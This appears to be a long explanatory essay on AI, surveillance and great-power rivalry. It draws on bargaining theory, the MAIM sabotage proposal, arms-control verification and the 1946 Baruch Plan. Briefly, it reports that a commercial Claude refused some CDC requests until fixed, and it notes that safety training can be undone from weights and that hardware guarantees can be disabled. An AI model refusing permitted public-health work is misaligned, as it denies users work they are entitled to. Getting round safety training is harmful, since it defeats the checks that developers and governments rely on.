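The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a different law, from 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge that decision in a different court. But it lost that case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing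 that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

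### Can suppliers and courts hold a government back?

One supplier's refusal does not stop a government that can buy from another. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. If each supplier independently had an 80% chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance, the chance that all of them refused would be 51% with three suppliers but only 11% with ten. Competition keeps any one supplier from dictating terms to a government, but it also makes it easier for the government to get around a supplier's ethical objections.

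Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract, and the company could not have enforced them. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Pentagon had claimed otherwise, and one of its officials warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war, a fear a dictator would also have about a supplier. The District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could do this.

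A restriction built into the model itself would be harder to ignore. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A model trained to refuse mass surveillance would do so wherever it ran. But the Pentagon tests models before it approves them, so it would probably notice the refusals and could choose a model that would comply.

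The courts did more for Anthropic than for the people AI might be used to watch. Lin's August ruling protects a company from punishment for criticising the government, but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the ruling did not settle whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. No court in the dispute has ruled on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

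The protection still matters. Under the ban on doing business with military contractors, Anthropic could have lost many private customers as well as the government's contracts. If a government can ruin any company that refuses its demands, other companies will learn not to refuse, and the public may never hear what they were asked to do. Lin, an independent judge, blocked the ban within a month, which a judge controlled by a dictator could not have done.

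Only a law can bind every supplier. In July 2026, a defence bill before Congress included a clause that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The clause would make it safer for companies to refuse, but a government that wanted mass surveillance could still look for a willing supplier or build the system itself. To prevent that, Congress would have to restrict the surveillance directly, and the courts would need to be able to check whether the government was complying.

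## Does watching rivals keep the peace between AI powers?

A law can restrain a government that watches its own citizens, but two rival powers have no court above them, so each can only watch the other and decide how to respond. Good information can prevent wars that begin with a mistake or a surprise. It helps much less when a country correctly sees that its rival will soon be far stronger, and may even lead that country to attack.

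### Why states fight when both would gain from a deal

War destroys lives and property, so two states should both prefer a peaceful settlement that reflects their chances of winning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what prevents them from reaching one.

Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10). Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good as war for both.

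Private information can prevent such a deal. If A has secretly improved its army and now has an 85% chance of winning, it will want at least 75. But B, which still believes the chance is 60%, will give up at most 70. A can say that it is stronger, but B has little reason to believe this, because a weak country would say the same thing to get a better deal.

A government can also lose an advantage by proving that it has one. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well the Japanese army could fight. If they had explained how they planned to win, the Russians could have prepared for it. A government with a new cyber weapon has the same problem, because demonstrating the weapon could show its rival which flaw to fix.

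Monitoring helps in such cases. If B could observe A's army for itself, it would know that it had to offer at least 75. But Fearon suspects that hidden military strength is seldom the main problem. He knew of no clear case in which leaders concluded from a rival's refusal to back down that their own side was less likely to win a war. Leaders much more often revised their views of the rival's willingness to fight, which is harder to observe from outside.

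### A promise that a rising power cannot keep

Two countries can also go to war when they know everything about each other. Suppose country A is becoming stronger and promises country B not to exploit its strength later. Nobody can make A keep this promise, so B may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a preventive war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large the shift in power must be. Let Δ be the fall in B's probability of winning, and d the share of the disputed benefits that war destroys. If B cares enough about the future, it attacks when

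Δ × (1 − d) > d

For example, suppose the disputed territory produces 100 a year forever, and a war would permanently cut that by 20%. B has a 60% chance of winning this year but only a 30% chance from next year on.

- If B attacks now, it can expect 60% of the remaining 80, or 48 a year.
- If B waits, A will have a 70% chance of winning and could expect 56 a year from a war. A will not settle for less than that, so B will get at most 44 a year.

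A can try to prevent an attack by giving B everything this year. B would then get 100 instead of the 48 it would get by attacking, but it would get 4 less in every later year. After 13 years, those losses would cancel out the gain of 52. B therefore attacks if it is patient enough to value a benefit next year at more than about 93% of the same benefit today.

If B's chance of winning fell by only 20 percentage points, it could get up to 52 a year in peace and would have no reason to attack. It has a reason only if the fall is greater than 25 points. Fearon stresses that B may attack even if it doesn't expect A to attack later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger.

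The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift needed to cause it. If war destroyed half of everything, no shift would be large enough in this example. But if B could settle the dispute with an attack that destroyed only 5%, a shift of just over 5 points would be enough. Sabotage that destroys little is therefore much more tempting than nuclear war.

The calculation assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today. But if A gained a decisive strategic advantage, it might win with almost no destruction and would not have to leave B anything. Even if a war now would destroy half of everything, B could expect 30 a year from fighting and close to nothing from waiting. A government that believed its rival was about to gain such an advantage might therefore choose a terrible war over peaceful surrender.

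B has made no mistake here that watching A more closely could correct. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. More knowledge can also lead competitors to take greater risks with safety, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

A rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. According to Fearon, European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make gains too. An AI leader might share chips or models for the same reason, though its rivals would want enough to protect themselves even if the leader later changed its mind.

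### When a build-up might be secret

Differences in economic growth cause some shifts in power, but Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that governments choose to make. If a rival could see such an investment perfectly, it could deter the government from starting by threatening to attack as soon as work began. In their model, transparency keeps the peace because it makes the threat of preventive war effective.

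If rivals might miss the investment, a government may be tempted to complete it in secret. A rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence.

The quality of intelligence can determine whether a rival attacks. Suppose a hidden weapons programme would do the rival 30 units of harm, and an attack that reliably stopped it would do the rival 10. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the programme exists is above one in three. The rival initially puts that chance at 50%, and its spies then find nothing. If they detect 80% of real programmes, the chance falls to 17% and the rival holds back. If they detect only 40%, the chance falls to 38% and the rival attacks, although in five out of eight such cases the other country has no programme.

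The United States made a mistake of this kind in 2003. It invaded Iraq largely because its government believed that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, but it found no stockpiles.

AI can shift power between countries through government projects or through widespread use by businesses. A government can decide not to build a huge data centre for military research, and a rival can threaten to punish it if it does. But a country may also grow stronger because thousands of its businesses use AI, and its government would find it very hard to stop them. Better intelligence about rivals therefore helps most with projects that a government could realistically abandon.

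In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND, Kreps argues that the most dangerous time may be a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how close their rivals are. She suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. Brundage, another contributor, considers speed itself dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security. Speed and transparency may also be hard to combine, since a company in a close race has more reason to keep its methods secret.

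### Did spy satellites prevent wars?

Reconnaissance satellites offer some evidence that watching rivals reduces conflict. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, examined pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010. They found fewer military disputes that killed many people if either the potential attacker or its target had satellites, and the effect was strongest if both did.

In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they explain that the result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. The result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but this is not a measure of how many wars satellites prevented. For much of the period few countries had satellites, and the leading owners also had nuclear weapons, so it is hard to be sure which of the two kept the peace.

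Satellites could plausibly help because they work even when the target knows about them, which is why Early and Gartzke call satellite reconnaissance "public" espionage. A human spy usually becomes useless once discovered. A government planning a surprise attack knows that its rival may see the troops gathering, and the rival has less reason to strike first out of fear. Both sides can also consider what satellites reveal when they negotiate, whereas a government that has stolen a secret must keep it hidden to use it.

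Muszyński-Sulima's (2023) history *Cold War in Space* likewise argues that the American and Soviet satellite programmes gave both sides unprecedented information and ended the shortage of intelligence that marked the early Cold War.

A country can see a rival's army without knowing what its leader intends. Satellites showed Russian troops gathering around Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, yet many observers thought President Putin was bluffing. In an article for 360info, Gartzke and Early note that Putin could not achieve strategic surprise and instead used the visible build-up to make demands of NATO. Russian commanders had to adjust their plans because of American and British predictions, but Russia still invaded.

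AI is also harder to observe than an army, because a satellite can photograph a data centre and its cooling equipment but not a better training method.

### When inspections help an attacker

Rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement, but what they see must not make the country easier to attack. The information inspectors need can also reveal other capabilities or targets, according to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a talk by Vaynman.

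Suppose a country has 100 military sites, and any one of them could contain a banned laboratory. To have a 90% chance of finding it, inspectors must visit 90 sites. If the country also hides 20 missile launchers among the 100 sites, the inspectors will see 18 of them on average. An agreement meant to reassure both sides would then leave the country with only about two launchers hidden from its rival.

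The inspectors could visit fewer sites, but with ten visits they would have only a 10% chance of finding the laboratory. There may be no number of visits that satisfies both countries. The problem is smaller if the banned activity takes place somewhere distinctive, far from anything else the country wants to hide.

Better sensors could cause the same problem without an agreement. If AI could combine satellite images, radar and sonar to track missile submarines and mobile launchers, it might allow the "safe first strike" Bostrom imagined.

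Fearon's 1995 paper explains why a large advantage from striking first is dangerous. Suppose each side has an 80% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 20% chance if its rival does, a difference of 60 percentage points. If the prize is worth 100 and their combined costs of war are below 60, at least one side will want to attack however they divide it. Both would prefer many peaceful divisions to war, but neither could trust the other not to strike.

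In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI will make a reliable disarming strike possible against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not test such a complex operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver warheads.

A simple calculation supports his caution. A single surviving missile submarine could destroy many cities, so an attacker would need to destroy them all. If a country had ten and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of destroying each, the attacker would destroy all ten only 35% of the time. To have a 90% chance of destroying all ten, it would need a 99% chance against each.

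Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that governments act on what they believe. Fear that a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike could therefore cause a war even if Fearon is right that no such strike is possible.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in 2025 that states could threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

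A government would first spy on a rival's project. If the project looked like a bid for dominance, the government could secretly corrupt the training process, then launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expected this response, none would have much to gain from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough for MAIM to describe the present situation already. They want governments to make it more stable, for example by clarifying how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

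Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, but under MAIM a government has to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, so it needs to recognise the danger in time. Suppose a project becomes recognisable as a bid for dominance six months before it would succeed. If the rival government needs three months to discover it, one to decide how to respond and one to carry out the sabotage, it finishes a month early. If faster AI research cuts the six months to three, the sabotage comes two months too late.

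Governments may not know what to look for, either. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum post, argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight. Governments that feared acting too late would then be tempted to act too early.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest watching for projects that try to automate AI research and set off an intelligence explosion. That would warn governments earlier than waiting for a superweapon. But AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and its share could grow gradually without passing an obvious threshold. A government might learn more from a spy inside the company than from any satellite, though it could not count on having a spy there.

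The threat of sabotage could make projects harder to monitor. Mueller lists hardening facilities, concealing them and making them resilient among the ways to discourage attacks. If both sides concealed their facilities, each would know less about the other's progress and have more reason to attack on suspicion, as Debs and Monteiro's model implies. Sabotage might not work for long anyway, because developers could restore a saved copy of a damaged model.

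Mueller also notes that a government may not be able to tell who carried out a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. An attacker that expects to remain anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation, and a victim that blames the wrong country could start a war. MAIM would be more stable if AI projects were easy to see and attacks were easy to trace, but governments have reasons to hide their projects and their attacks.

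### When does sabotage become the rational choice?

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. The simplest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would do best by cooperating, but each gains by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. These made-up payoffs have that structure, with A's payoff first:

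| | B cooperates | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| A sabotages | 12, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B cooperates, A gets 12 by sabotaging and 10 by cooperating. If B sabotages, A gets 4 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. The same is true for B, so both sabotage and get 4.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will deter dangerous projects, but in Root's simplest game both countries end up carrying out the sabotage. The outlook worsens when Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Repetition strengthens the rivals' reasons to compete in these models, although it often helps rivals cooperate because each can punish the other later.

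Root finds a possible way out when the model includes risks to both countries, such as misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous technology. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each country 100. It has a 3% chance of happening if one of them sabotages the other and a 5% chance if both do. Subtracting the expected costs gives:

| | B cooperates | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 10, 10 | −2, 9 |
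| A sabotages | 9, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now does better by cooperating if B cooperates, but it still does better by sabotaging if B sabotages. With these numbers, A should cooperate only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Shared danger makes an agreement possible, and monitoring could give each country enough confidence in the other's compliance to keep it.

### Can a leader prove that it will not use its lead?

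In a later defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) object that Hendrycks and Khoja did not consider whether a leading state could deliberately earn that trust. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so.

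The United States might not have to reassure an adversary completely. The adversary may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other countries' independence. If the adversary thought there was a 50% chance of each, given the ones before it, the overall risk would be 12.5%. If reassurance cut the last chance to 20%, the risk would fall to 5%. That might prevent a war that the adversary would start only at a risk of 10% or more. The reassurance would also have to last only until the adversary expected to catch up.

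Patell and Guest identify two large obstacles. America's behaviour today may reveal little about how it would act with far more power, and penalties that seem severe now might then seem trivial. America's intentions could also change if new leaders took office or the current ones became more ambitious.

Governments often try to prove their intentions by accepting some cost. Patell and Guest compare four ways of doing this:

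| Type of cost | How it works | Would it reassure a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A leader makes a public promise and loses reputation by breaking it | A little, but a dominant country may not care |
| Sunk cost | The country pays now, whatever it does later | Hardly, because an aggressive country would pay too |
| Instalment cost | The country keeps paying, whatever it does later | Hardly, for the same reason |
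| Reducible cost | The country pays now and recovers the money if it shows restraint | Possibly, if the sum is large enough |

A country that expected to gain 1,000 from world domination would spend 50 to look harmless. It would change its plans only if it stood to lose more than 1,000 by dominating others. A reducible cost could create that risk if the United States placed valuable assets in escrow and forfeited them if it broke its promise not to dominate. But it is hard to think of assets worth more than control of the world, or of anyone who could withhold them from a country that controlled it.

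Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it impossible for the United States to use AI in this way, for example because its systems lack the necessary abilities or refuse to help. The government could start by having respect for other countries' sovereignty written into the documents that tell developers how their AI should behave. This would be a useful signal, but users can often get AI systems to do things their developers meant to prevent.

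Even an AI that reliably refused to design weapons could help to invent a material that people then used in weapons, or help to build a successor that had no such restrictions. Making every successor inherit the rule would be harder still, and could prevent people from correcting dangerous mistakes in the AI's goals. Someone could also use the same method to lock in much worse rules.

Restraint would also have to cover companies. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A promise of restraint that left out the companies with the best AI would probably not reassure those researchers.

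Patell and Guest think a combination of measures, including regular diplomacy, might reassure an adversary that is unsure of American capabilities and intentions. They think it is much harder to reassure one that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Restraint therefore seems most useful early, while nobody knows who will lead or how much a lead will matter.

### What can inspectors verify about chips and training runs?

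For a foreclosure guarantee to reassure a rival completely, the rival would have to believe two things: that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not help to attack it, and that there are no powerful systems it does not know about. Patell and Guest consider both very difficult to verify. Inspectors would have the most success with large physical objects and the least with ideas:

| Question | Useful evidence | What could remain hidden |
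|---|---|---|
| Where are the largest data centres? | Satellite images and electricity use | Smaller or disguised sites |
| How many advanced chips does a country have? | Manufacturers' production and sales records | Smuggled chips and unreported production |
| Is a known data centre training a large model? | Power use and records from the chips | False records and the model's purpose |
| What can a known model do? | Tests with full access to the model | Abilities the tests miss or later training adds |
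| Has a rival found a better training method? | Spies and published research | Most discoveries that a company keeps secret |

An agreement to limit large training runs would be easier to check than one to limit what AI can do. Suppose a banned model would take 100,000 chips 100 days to train. A country that had hidden 5,000 chips would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, so inspectors would have time to find them. But if better methods cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, training an equally capable model on those chips would take only 222 days with the methods available two years later, so inspectors would have to be able to detect smaller and smaller numbers of hidden chips.

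Chips could enforce some limits themselves if developers built in mechanisms that record what the chips are doing or prevent certain kinds of training. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, might still need several years of development, according to sources that Patell and Guest cite. It would not cover older chips that lack the mechanism, and a country with physical control of its chips might find a way to disable it.

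Checking a model once would not be enough either, because anyone with its weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model running in a military data centre was still the version they had tested.

Developers may not want inspectors to learn how their models work, especially if the inspectors come from a rival country. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of its research, even though it had given METR access voluntarily, and a Chinese inspector would probably see less. The structured transparency methods that Trask and colleagues describe could help, for example by confirming, without revealing the code, that a training run stayed below an agreed size. But both governments would first have to trust the equipment that did the checking.

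A joint AI project could give its members better access to one another's work, but each would still have to rule out secret projects elsewhere. That might require inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere. A demand for such inspectors also arose in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy.

Political timing may matter as much as technology. Uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree on arms control, according to the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, which summarises Vaynman's 2026 book. If engineers had already tested a verification system, governments could act quickly when such an opportunity arose.

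In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same chips and models can serve hospitals, banks and armies, whereas nuclear programmes use distinctive facilities. Inspectors monitoring military AI would therefore have to look deeply into both the economy and the armed forces.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore want leading states and companies to form a cartel that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Its members could require separate hardware, watermarks or particular safety procedures, and companies that complied would gain access to valuable markets. These measures would help inspectors with systems that a government admitted were military, but they would help less with a civilian model that chemists use to develop medicines, because an army could also use it to develop weapons.

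## What do the historical analogies show?

In 1946 governments tried to put the atomic bomb under international control. Only the United States had the bomb then, so the episode is also evidence of what a country does with a large lead.

### Why did the nuclear monopoly not become domination?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For most of that time it had very few bombs, as figures released by the American Department of Energy (1993) show:

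| Year | Warheads | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Some prominent people wanted to use force before the American nuclear monopoly ended. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists the American generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them. The military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy or have its atomic facilities bombed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. An audience member at one of his speeches remembered him arguing that the two powers would fight sooner or later, and that America had to attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

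Russell made the standard argument for preventive war, and the coming shift in power was large. But an attack might not have worked. American planners had little idea where the Soviet atomic facilities were, and the United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947. Even a limited strike would probably have started a general war. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, and the Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. American voters were tired of war and wanted the remaining troops back.

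Many officials also saw no need to hurry. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to copy it soon. Some officials were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Yet in September 1944 the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one.

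This overconfidence may have helped keep the peace. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible information about Soviet progress could have triggered a war. A government that overestimates its lead in AI might likewise feel able to wait, but might change its mind if it had better intelligence.

In the terms of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the Soviet Union lagged four years behind the United States in building an atomic bomb, but the United States would have needed longer than that to prepare an effective attack. The American arsenal more than tripled in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. A country can therefore be the only one with a revolutionary weapon and still lack a decisive strategic advantage.

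A lead in AI could be more decisive than America's atomic monopoly was in one way and less decisive in another. An atomic bomb could destroy a city, but it could not find a hidden factory or occupy a country. Advanced AI might help with both. But Stalin had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and America's main rivals now do. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed equal.

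### Why did the Baruch Plan fail?

In early 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power authority, drew up a plan to prevent a nuclear arms race. Its scientific advisers, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not trust inspections alone, so they proposed a United Nations agency that would own all the material needed for bombs and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Countries could still run nuclear power stations. The agency would spread its plants around the world so that no country could seize them all if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs only in the last stage of the plan.

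President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission that it faced a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His version was harder for the Soviet Union to accept than the committee's. It would have removed the veto that permanent members of the UN Security Council had over atomic matters, and it threatened violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. It also would have begun with a survey of Soviet resources.

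Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, saw the problem with this order. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: the Americans did not know how much uranium it had or how far its scientists had got. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal both before the United States gave up anything.

The Soviet reply had the opposite flaw. It would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, but would have let each country punish its own violators and kept the veto. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

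Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to counterbalance the Soviet army, and some supported international control only as long as the United States had to give up little for it. The dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe was also severe, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown American bombers where to strike.

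The original committee had put much hope in "denaturing", a way of treating uranium and plutonium so that reactors could use them but bomb-makers could not. Other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical, and it never worked well enough. An AI treaty that depended on untested safeguards inside chips would run a similar risk.

The episode still offers some encouragement. A country with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history officially proposed to give it up, and Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the talks got as far as they did. But this happened just after a catastrophic war, when everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Governments may have to act on AI without any such demonstration. AI is also harder to control because private companies develop it and businesses everywhere already use it.

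Two differences favour an agreement on AI. Today's great powers know far more about each other than the Americans and Soviets did. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought these powers' interests were also less opposed, though that may now look too hopeful.

### Which number of great powers is most peaceful?

Political scientists have compared whole eras to judge whether the world is generally safer with one power or several, because a single episode cannot show this. They have argued for almost every answer.

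Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in 1964 that many great powers are safer than two. Two powers have one relationship between them, whereas five have ten, so countries that disagree about one issue are more likely to need each other on another. Each government also has to divide its attention, so if there are five powers, it can give each rival only about a quarter on average. It will react less strongly when a rival builds more weapons, because many of those weapons may be meant for use against another country.

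In the same year, Kenneth Waltz argued in an article that a world with two superpowers is more stable than one with several great powers. He reasoned that each superpower watches its main opponent constantly, so neither is likely to misjudge the other badly. He also argued that neither depends so much on an ally that it must follow that ally into a war, as several great powers did in 1914. Waltz later admitted that the article had confused how peaceful a system is with how long it lasts.

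In 1999, William Wohlforth made the case for a single great power. He argued that no other state could hope to beat the United States in a contest for world leadership, so none would try. Smaller rivalries would also be less dangerous, because everyone would know who would win once the United States took a side.

Monteiro agreed that great powers cannot fight each other if there is only one, but argued that other kinds of war become more likely. With no other great power to protect it, a weak state that fears the dominant power has to submit or arm itself, and the dominant power may attack to stop it from arming. If the dominant power instead withdraws from a region, the states there may fight among themselves.

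Monteiro supported this with a count of the years that great powers have spent at war. One great power existing for one year counts as one great-power year:

| Period | Great powers | Great-power years | Years at war | Share at war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 791 | 143 | 18% |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 88 | 14 | 16% |
| 1990–2011 | One | 22 | 13 | 59% |

The United States fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq during the last of these periods. Those 22 years make up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the years the country has spent at war.

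The 59% is based on only one country and four wars. Kuwait and Kosovo account for only two of the 13 years. The rest come from Afghanistan and Iraq, which the United States invaded after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Without those two wars, the share would be 9%, the lowest of the three. A year of bombing Serbia also counts the same as a year of the First World War.

The data include only one two-power era and one single-power era, and more careful counting can't solve that problem. Both eras came after the invention of nuclear weapons, and those weapons may explain the absence of war between great powers better than the number of great powers does. Monteiro acknowledges that the single-power era is too short to test his theory. In *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, Terhalle (2011) replied that unipolarity is more peaceful than Monteiro's theory predicts, partly because ties between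 states are no longer as adversarial as it assumes.

Monteiro's argument applies best to an AI leader that is well ahead but cannot control everyone. Weak states without nuclear weapons would have a strong reason to get them, and the leader would have a strong reason to prevent that. In his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro expects that American dominance in a nuclear world could last but would produce frequent conflict. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could disarm the weak states, and the theory would no longer apply.

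AI could also weaken the case for many powers. Deutsch and Singer assumed that governments have limited attention, but a government with millions of AI analysts could watch ten rivals as closely as one and respond to every new weapon as if the weapon were aimed at it.

### Did Europe benefit from having many rulers?

Even if several powers fight more often than one, their competition might leave people better off in the long run. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that this happened in Europe. Large empires repeatedly dominated China, but nobody reunited western Europe after the fall of Rome. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Escape from Rome* (2019), one power dominated East Asia for 68% of the years between 220 BCE and 1875, while in Europe several powers balanced one another 98% of the time.

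Scheidel thinks the division of Europe made modern economic growth possible because no ruler could stop an innovation everywhere. In the early fifteenth century, China's Ming dynasty sent enormous fleets across the Indian Ocean, but the voyages ended when opinion at court changed. Christopher Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his expedition, but he could take the idea to Spain.

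Koyama (2021) explains in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review of Scheidel's book, that Europeans with unpopular ideas could also flee to another country, and that conservative rulers could not coordinate to suppress them. Scholars across Europe still shared enough of a culture to read and criticise one another's work. In China, by contrast, the Qing dynasty repeatedly persecuted intellectuals whose writings it considered disloyal.

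European kings also tended to be weak. After Rome fell, its tax system gradually disappeared, so kings had to bargain with nobles and towns for money and soldiers. Over time this bargaining produced parliaments.

These advantages came with frequent wars. Scheidel describes a "violently competitive state system" that lasted until the Second World War in an interview with Stanford News, *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says* (2019). In an article for Rorotoko, he adds that this fragmentation caused great suffering outside Europe. Competition drove European states to seek colonies, and the people they conquered had no share in the bargaining within those states.

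Koyama reports that wars were more common in Europe than in a united China, but that the most devastating wars before modern times took place in China. A possible explanation is that an empire prevents many small wars, but its collapse affects everyone at once. A world under one AI power might similarly have long periods of peace and a small risk of an exceptionally bad failure.

Historians disagree about how much of Europe's later wealth came from its division. Some date the gap between Europe and China to the late eighteenth century and stress the resources Europe took from its colonies. Scheidel replies that rivalry sent Europeans overseas in the first place. Joel Mokyr puts more weight on culture, and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on the struggle between state and society inside each country. The historian Tonio Andrade points out that China was also often divided and at war before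 1683. According to Reason, Ian Morris argues almost the reverse of Scheidel's case, that war created larger states, which then made their people safer and richer.

Koyama finds Scheidel's emphasis on division fairly persuasive but notes that nobody can yet say how much it mattered. Division alone was clearly not enough, since many parts of western Europe remained poorer than the most advanced Asian societies for centuries after the fall of Rome. The Greek and Italian city-states grew rich while divided, but they were too small to keep paying for their defence against larger neighbours.

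The same features would have different effects in a world of AI powers. Rulers who can't stop useful inventions can't stop dangerous ones either, so Europe's experience is reassuring only if future technology contains nothing like Bostrom's black ball. Kings created parliaments because they needed their subjects' money and service. Automated states could compete as hard and invent as much without bargaining with their people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

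### How did a few hundred soldiers conquer empires?

Europe stayed divided partly because would-be conquerors such as Napoleon faced alliances against them. In Mexico, the alliance formed behind the conqueror.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by 1521 he had destroyed the Aztec Empire. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean and took control of much of its trade.

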